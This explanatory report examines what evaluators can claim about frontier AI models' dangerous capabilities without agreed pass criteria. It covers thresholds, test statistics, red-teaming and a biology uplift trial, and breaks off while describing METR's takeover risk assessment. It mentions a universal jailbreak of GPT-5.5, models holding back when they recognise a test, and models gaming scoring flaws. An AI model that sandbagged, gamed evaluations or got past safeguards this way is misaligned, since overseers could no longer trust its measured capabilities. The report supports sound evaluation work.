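# What evaluators can legitimately claim about an AI model when no pass criteria exist

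## What is a pass criterion, and why do tests for dangerous capabilities lack one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, or that would make the model itself hard to control. These tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, began publishing policies on these tests in September 2023. They report results in a system card, which is released with a new model and describes its tests and protections. Outside organizations also run their own tests and publish their conclusions.

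A pass criterion is a rule, set before testing, that defines which results are acceptable. Food inspectors and bridge engineers work with such rules, but testers of dangerous AI capabilities mostly have none. They can report that a model solved 16 of 18 challenges in breaking cryptography in February 2026, but nobody has decided whether 16 is too many.

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that solved the 16 challenges, states that the company ran every evaluation in-house except where the card names an outside tester. Government institutes examine some models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to probe Opus 4.6 on biology and hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested it. Non-profit groups also supply or run tests. For example, METR measures how much work models can do on their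 own, and SecureBio writes virology questions. Red teams attack or probe a model to find failures, and more than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists did this for Opus 4.6. Anyone outside the developer who tests a model, or reviews the developer's evidence about it, is a third-party evaluator.

An evaluation produces a measurement, such as the share of tasks a model completes. An assessment is a judgement, usually based on many evaluations and other evidence such as expert opinion. Both should start from a threat model, which describes one route to serious harm by specifying who the attacker is, what they can already do, and at which step the model would help. Testers work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, extra tools, further training or more computing power. They often test a version of the model without its safeguards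 (the filters, monitors and refusals that developers place in or around it), because a refusal hides what the model can do.

### A test with a pass mark and a test without one

A roadside breath test for alcohol has a pass criterion, which is the legal limit on the device's reading. The officer doesn't need to judge how alcohol affects driving, because other people have already done that work. Engineers established how the readings relate to blood alcohol, researchers established how blood alcohol relates to crashes, and a legislature decided how much added danger to accept.

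Two of the virology tests for Opus 4.6 require the model to work through the steps by which someone could acquire a dangerous virus. Anthropic set two thresholds for the score. It treats a score below 50%, a rule-out result, as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability of concern, and a score above 80%, a rule-in result, as strong evidence that the model has it. Scores in between call for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task and 90% on a task about a SARS coronavirus.

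Neither number works like the limit on the breath test. Anthropic explains that when a model gets past a rule-out line, the test is no longer useful for ruling out the capability, but this does not show that the model has it. A rule-in result does not decide the matter either. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence and decide which safeguards the model needs. No test score determines whether the remaining danger is acceptable to people outside the company.

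### Three missing links

The breath test works because its reading indicates blood alcohol, blood alcohol predicts danger, and the legal limit is based on that danger. For AI models, each of these connections is weak or absent.

A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak attempt to draw out its best performance. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a motivated user could extract. Scores can also be too high, for instance when testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, or when the answers have leaked into the training data. On saturated benchmarks, the best models score so close together that small differences between them mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis that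 found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The survey also found no single safety protocol that testers apply consistently across frontier models, so a score from one company often has no counterpart at another.

Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to build a real weapon, so evaluators use harmless substitute tasks. They must then show that success on these tasks correlates with success on the real one.

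Even if a model can troubleshoot difficult laboratory work, the danger depends on who has access, whether the safeguards hold, what attackers could already do without the model, and what other obstacles they face. The AI Security Institute holds that turning evaluation results into risk assessments requires detailed risk modelling, and that this modelling often needs highly sensitive information about attackers. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a limited understanding of the threat actors and of how to map capabilities to real-world risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. It was also unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge from books, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about this.

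Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on a set of questions, written by SecureBio, about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. The model scored 60%, while biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic expected that a model that did badly on the test could not help with creative weapons work, but it did not know what a good score meant and wrote that it was unclear where to set a "passing score". Opus 4.6 therefore scored too high for the test to rule out that it could help with such work, but the score did not establish that it could.

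*From risk to what society accepts.* Even if the other problems were solved and an evaluator could show that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one in a hundred thousand, someone would still have to decide whether that is too much. The answer depends on the benefits, who would bear the harm and what other models are already available, and evaluators cannot settle it by testing.

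High-risk industries deal with this by stating a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that an organisation will accept, in terms of probability and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scoring involves judgement, and it covers companies' written policies rather than their practices. The written policy is still what matters for a pass criterion, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a tolerance it does not disclose.

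### Why company thresholds do not fill the gap

The nearest thing to a pass criterion is the capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found such thresholds in nine of the twelve published company policies. Although they fall short of pass criteria, these thresholds give evaluators something to test for and make it harder for a company to ignore an alarming result.

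Each developer writes its own thresholds, and the wording varies. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is met if a model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's was met if a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools of 2023, when the public had chatbots that it lacked in 2021. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same trial results could meet one of these thresholds but not another. Microsoft defends verbal thresholds as flexible while the understanding of risk is still young. That is a fair reason to use them, but the same flexibility means two competent reviewers might apply them differently. METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

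A model can also cross a threshold without failing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. One way for a model to meet that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, met the threshold, and the company released it with stronger protections. This was consistent with OpenAI's policy, which requires a model at the threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI itself decides how much risk is acceptable, because it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

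Developers can also revise the thresholds. Until April 2025, OpenAI had committed not to release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under its revised policy, the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. By the end of May, it had clarified the threshold for automated AI research and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

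Some of these changes are reasonable, because companies wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen the models in question, and they should change rules that turn out to be bad. Stelling and colleagues object specifically that some commitments have weakened without a clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is adapting to what it has learned or backing away from its commitments. Anthropic at least published its reasons. In its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

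Anthropic (2026) found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, not least because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, while acknowledging that different actors may have very different ideas of a good argument.

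### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

The Opus 4.6 decision shows how a developer reaches a conclusion when measurements can't settle the question. The threshold, which Anthropic called AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and had reduced them to acceptable levels.

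No test directly measures whether a model could replace a researcher, so Anthropic used smaller research tasks as rule-out tests. It reasoned that a model that could not do these tasks could not replace a researcher. Each task had its own numerical threshold.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 100-fold | 190-fold (standard set-up), 427-fold (experimental set-up) |
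| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Second suite of research tasks, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecasting, hard variant (lower error is better) | 5.3 | 5.86, not crossed |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8%, not crossed |

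The code-speed result drew the most attention. Anthropic set the task's threshold at a 100-fold speedup and estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and Anthropic's summary compared this result with the 300-fold figure. With the standard scaffold, the same model reached 190-fold, which is above the threshold but a little under the 200-fold that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert effort. Whether the model had done about a day's work or more than a week's therefore depended on the scaffold, and a better one might have raised the result further.

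Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests had saturated and no longer helped to rule anything out. It still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, based mainly on a survey of sixteen of its own staff. It called this a "gray zone" because it was unclear how far the model was from the threshold, and said the case was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It also wrote the report on sabotage risks that crossing the threshold would have required.

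A model can beat most of the rule-out numbers and still be below the threshold. The tests can only rule a capability out, so a high score doesn't show whether the model has it. The judgement that the model was below the threshold may have been right, since speeding up a piece of code is much less demanding than managing weeks of ambiguous research. But that judgement rested on a staff survey for which Anthropic had set no rule-out number in advance, so readers could not check it against any rule.

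Anthropic also changed a threshold in the biology part of the same assessment. It had experts write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with the model's help, and counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, it had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought the stricter number better reflected what goes wrong when people use a protocol in a laboratory. The change made no difference this time, since the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds. The group using the previous model, which had an extra day to work, had averaged 5.6, about one failure above the old threshold and almost four above the new one.

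Anthropic's policy contained no formal capability threshold for hacking. Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. The company added safeguards on its own judgement.

### Can an outside evaluator certify a model as safe?

The UK government's AI Security Institute declined to set a standard, although it does not sell the models it tests. *Early lessons*, which the institute wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, calls the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The institute saw evaluations as useful for checking companies' claims, finding weaknesses that developers can repair and keeping governments informed.

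The institute wanted to get closer to a pass criterion. Its stated goal was to tie each capability threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which results would count as above the threshold. Evaluators could then use scores to tell whether a model had reached a named level of capability, but the plan would leave governments to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The institute thought governments should have a significant role in setting thresholds.

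Meanwhile, it used two more modest measures. It preregistered its evaluations: before receiving a model, staff wrote down and approved the methods, scoring, comparison groups and kind of headline claims they expected to make. It also tested in tiers, so that a worrying result from quick automated tests led to expert red-teaming and, if concern persisted, to trials with human participants. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a flattering reading after the fact, and testing in tiers focuses effort where it is needed, but neither turns a result into a pass or a fail. The developers' view had changed little by 2026, when Anthropic wrote that the science of model evaluation could not yet provide conclusive answers.

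### What the law supplies

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code comes closest to requiring a pass criterion. Under Commitment 4, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", use them to determine whether the risks from their model are acceptable, and then decide whether to go ahead. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, adds that the criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. Signatories therefore choose the content of their criteria within a form that the Code sets. Companies may also comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the start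 of enforcement by the European Commission.

California's Senate Bill 53 is similar. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify catastrophic capabilities. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A vague threshold is harder to breach than a precise one, so companies have little reason to write precise ones. New York's RAISE Act, as Anthropic describes it, also requires developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) already uses its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets the Californian and European rules.

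The United States has no federal pass criterion. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a scheme of risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress ever made the release of an advanced model depend on government approval, officials would need a pass criterion to decide whether to approve it.

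## What does a test result show by itself?

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated attack against a company's computer network. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

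That result describes ten runs. Readers usually want to know something more general, such as whether the model can break into networks, what it cannot do, how large the risk is, or whether the model is safe. Answering any of these questions requires premises beyond the ten runs.

| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| "It can do X" | The success was genuine, and the scoring checked what actually happened |
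| "It cannot do Y" | The testers drew out the model's best performance, made enough attempts, and used tasks that anyone capable of Y would pass |
| "The risk is low" | The testers considered every serious route to harm and know what attackers could do with the model and its safeguards |
| "It is safe" | People will use the system under the conditions that the evidence covers, and someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk |

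The smallest inference from a test result is that a model that did X can do X. Even then, testers have to check how the model succeeded, because it can earn credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or recalling a leaked answer. They also have to confirm that the task was actually done. *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a Microsoft paper by Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), gives the example of an AI agent that announces it has issued a refund. The announcement does not prove that any money moved, and a tester would have to check the account records.

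Even then, saying that a model "can" do something is imprecise. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that researchers had not examined what they mean by it. Three successes in ten attempts prove that Mythos Preview can complete the simulation in the sense that it sometimes does, but its reliability remains very uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Reliability would matter to someone who gets only one chance, but it may not matter to an attacker who can easily retry.

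AISI limited its conclusion to the kind of conditions it tested. It wrote that the model is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

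### Why successes and failures carry different weight

A single genuine success proves that a model can do a task under at least one set of conditions. Failures do not prove that it cannot do the task, because testers can try only a few sets of conditions and the model might succeed under others, including with prompts and tools that nobody has written yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

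On the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. When another project gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each and 100% with several. The original 5% was an accurate measurement of one setup, but anyone who took it for the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of 20.

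Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI wrote that this "does not necessarily show" that the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version had the ability, but it made the claim "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" false even though the model's name had not changed.

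According to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), failure on a harmless substitute task rules out the dangerous task only if doing the dangerous task requires the ability to do the substitute. If there is another way to reach the same end, the failure proves little. The substitute must be at least as demanding as the dangerous task for a success to show that the model can do the dangerous one. The rule-out tests for Claude Opus 4.6 were not demanding enough for a success to show this.

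A failed test can still be strong evidence. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the model were dangerous. If that probability is q₁ and the probability of success against an acceptable model is q₀, a failed test multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

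Suppose a test succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so an evaluator who began at even odds would put the chance of danger at 10%. If the test instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure multiplies the odds by two thirds, and the same evaluator would put the chance at 40%. Failure is much stronger evidence that a model is acceptable in the first case, even though both tests succeed equally often against dangerous models.

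Testers can estimate q₁ by running the same test on a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often the test detects the capability in them. The estimate may be too high for the model under test, for instance if that model recognises the test and holds back.

Kaur's result qualifies Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion but does not overturn it. No set of failures can establish an absolute ceiling on a model's capabilities, but failing a test with a well-measured detection rate can show that a model is unlikely to have a specific capability. The main difficulty is with capabilities that no existing model has, because testers have no reference model on which to measure the detection rate.

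### How much zero successes can rule out

When a model attempts a task many times and always fails, a short calculation gives the highest success rate that the failures leave open. Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, an evaluator rejects any value of p that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

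(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the equation becomes −np ≈ −3.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

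The "95%" means that evaluators who used this method on many models would set the limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular model is under its limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the model beforehand.

Doctors face the same problem when a complication has not yet occurred in a small group of patients. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

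A low upper limit on the success rate per attempt can still allow a large chance of success over many attempts. After 100 failures, the evaluator cannot exclude a success rate of 2.95%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵⁰, or 78%, in 50 further attempts and 95% in 100. These figures are the worst case that the data allow, and the model's true success rate may be zero.

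The size of the test therefore limits how rare a harm it can detect. Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful answers to any of them, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests would still get a clean result 59% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, testers would need 2,995 prompts. They would need 299 for a harm rate of one in 100, and 29,956 for a rate of one in 10,000.

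Clean results on common harms can therefore be quite informative. Kaur compares two possible models, one that gives harmful answers 1% of the time and one that gives them 0.5% of the time. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds about 14-fold towards the safer model. One harmful answer in 520 also favours the safer model, by about sevenfold, because the worse model would produce about five on average. A single harmful answer shows that the model can produce one, but estimating how often it does so requires both the number of failures and the number of prompts.

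### Why attackers break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test tasks represent the tasks that matter. Both assumptions are often false, even without an attacker.

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt from a template tends to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly the answers to prompts from the same template resemble each other. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends that evaluators model the grouping by template directly when they calculate a limit.

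Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, shows how the choice of unit can change a claim. It reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. Readers could therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful. The share of harmful responses is closer to users' risk, because users receive individual responses.

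Representativeness is harder to fix. A run of failures supports an upper limit on the success rate only for tasks like those in the test. Applying that limit to other tasks requires an argument that the model would perform similarly on them. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

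Attackers pick the requests that seem most likely to work rather than drawing them at random, so their success rate can be far higher than the average over a test set. They also learn from each refusal, so later attempts can have a better chance than earlier ones. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can reuse it. An upper limit of 0.3% per attempt would then be of little use to a developer, because the next attempts might use that method and succeed nearly every time.

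### How the computing budget changes the score

A tester also has to decide when to stop the model, usually by setting a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when AISI raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still increasing at 100 million. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that setup and budget, and also as a lower-bound estimate where testers have pushed as far as is feasible.

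AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could complete The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks, models solved about 8% only after using 10 million tokens or more. A tester who had stopped before 10 million tokens would have recorded all of these as failures.

The effect on time horizons is larger. A model's time horizon is the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that AISI estimates it would complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend of improvement among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied on the test with the smaller budget would underestimate both the current models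 and how quickly new ones were improving.

AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time it takes a skilled human. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for serious attacks. So far, AISI has shown this relationship only for hacking and software engineering.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the institute's technical paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For the five benchmarks outside hacking, they allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt and had the model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up. They also let it submit up to 999 answers. In one version, they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they did not. The researchers chose simple methods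 that work across benchmarks, so their results are lower bounds too, and a team that tailored its tools to one task might do better.

More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the budget testers normally use. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running code, and helps little when it gets no feedback. But a flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit, because scores can also level off when the test caps the number of turns, runs out of time or handles the model's memory badly, as McFadyen and colleagues note.

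Results at low budgets matter too, because they show what a poorly funded attacker could do. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a model that rarely succeeds may still be useful to an attacker who can afford to repeat the attempt. It can be reasonable to claim that a model "cannot" do something within a given budget if the attackers in the threat model have no more to spend. But that claim goes out of date as token prices fall, because the same money then buys more tokens.

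AISI sometimes keeps the token budget low so that it can compare models from different years, and it says so when it does. Its full interpretation of one result was that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in the institute's setup, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

### What a red team can prove

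AISI's expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single method that gets past the model's safeguards across many requests. According to OpenAI, it got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests the company had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. That finding disproves any claim that the tested safeguards could withstand expert attackers.

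The finding does not show how many real attackers would discover such a method or how much damage they would do with it. Palia and colleagues warn against treating the failure rate in a red-team exercise as the rate in ordinary use, because red teams deliberately search for failures. They add that a developer often does not need to know the rate in ordinary use. If a model gives usable help with building a chemical weapon even once, that may be reason enough to restrict it.

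When a red team finds nothing, the result is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. If an expert sends 100 requests and adjusts each one based on the last, the attempts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Under the zero-success formula, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar team would succeed is 95% after one failed campaign and 45% after five independent failed campaigns. Evaluators would need 59 such campaigns to bring it below 5%.

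These limits don't account for the team's skill. A failed campaign can be much more informative with a positive control, in which the team tries to break safeguards known to be weak. If the team reliably succeeds, it would probably notice a similar weakness here. Without such evidence, "we found no universal jailbreak" is mostly a description of the search and only weak evidence about the safeguards.

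Three features of the search matter most:

- **Skill.** Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse test is convincing only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think this is feasible against amateurs but may not be against states, which have more resources and whose abilities are secret.
- **Hours.** A team that stops after a week has shown nothing about an attacker who works for a year. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute also reported that red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once.
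- **Access.** Testers may receive a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further, which puts them ahead of attackers who only have the public product. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, attackers gain the same access and the advantage disappears.

A developer could report that a named team of specialists, working for a stated number of hours with the access of an ordinary customer, found no universal jailbreak in a particular version. To claim that "the safeguards are robust", it would also have to argue that real attackers will be no more skilled, patient or well equipped than the team. OpenAI warns that a test of simple prompting supports only a claim about simple prompting, and that a test can exaggerate the danger if it gives red-teamers far more resources than the relevant attackers have.

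### A trial that found no significant difference

Trials with human participants address the question of real harm more directly, but a negative result raises the same problem. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques.

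The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One had 76 people with access to the internet but no AI models. The other had 77 people who could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen such requests. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

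Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). This interval is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters, having no effect, or raising it to about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, which would be about 17%.

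"No significant difference" means that the data did not rule out a true difference of zero. To conclude that the difference was zero or trivial, the researchers would have needed an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that matters. Nine successes among 153 people were too few for that. The team had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Given how few did, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

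Other measures point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. Under this model, AI help would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of some benefit is 85.5%. (This interval comes from a different analysis than the earlier one, and their upper ends match by coincidence.) This is better evidence about the size of the effect than the main comparison alone,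 but it is less secure than a planned analysis because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had finished, and because the result depends on how the model shares information between tasks.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. Whether the first claim is justified depends on what "substantially" means. The evidence counts against a tripling of the success rate under the trial's conditions but does not exclude a doubling, which many people would call substantial for a task that could contribute to a biological weapon.

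The conditions also limit how far the result generalizes. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Better-trained users might have gained more. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial did not include experts or newer models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

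### From a missing capability to low risk and safety

Convincing evidence that a model lacks one capability does not show that its overall risk is low. *Declare and Justify* asks developers to defend the premise that they have considered every relevant route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to do this for misuse by people, with help from experts who understand the attackers. They see no way to do it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find a route that no human has thought of. The AI Security Institute found that models performed very differently across areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much help they could give in another.

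A conclusion about a model may also not hold for the product people use. Palia and colleagues describe an assistant that can search a company's files and send email. Tests of the underlying model against malicious instructions cannot establish that this assistant will keep the files confidential, because its permissions create new ways for information to leak. Conversely, strict access controls may make some of the model's weaknesses harmless. A security assistant might accurately summarise every scan it ran and still leave a company exposed because it never scanned the most important machines.

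Calling a system safe also requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Kaur derives the answer from the evaluator's starting odds that the model is dangerous and from how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a release unnecessarily. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need results strong enough to shift the odds 100-fold. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often, this takes 915 independent prompts without a harmful answer. If the dangerous model's rate is one in 10,000 and the acceptable one's is again half that, it takes 92,097. A regulator who considers a dangerous release only 10 times as bad would need about half as many prompts in each case.

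## How can an evaluator judge risk without an agreed threshold?

An evaluator without an agreed threshold can choose its own reference points, publish them, and argue that a model falls below them. METR did this in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It assessed the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and possibly kill large numbers of people. METR concluded that this risk was "very low" for the AI agents OpenAI would develop over the next six months if progress stayed on trend. METR's argument starts from a measurement of the model's time horizon.

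### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon works like the one AISI uses for hacking, except that METR's main figure uses a 50% success rate rather than 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means METR expects a model to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and got most of the human completion times by paying contractors to do the tasks. The model then attempted the tasks, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures.

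If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

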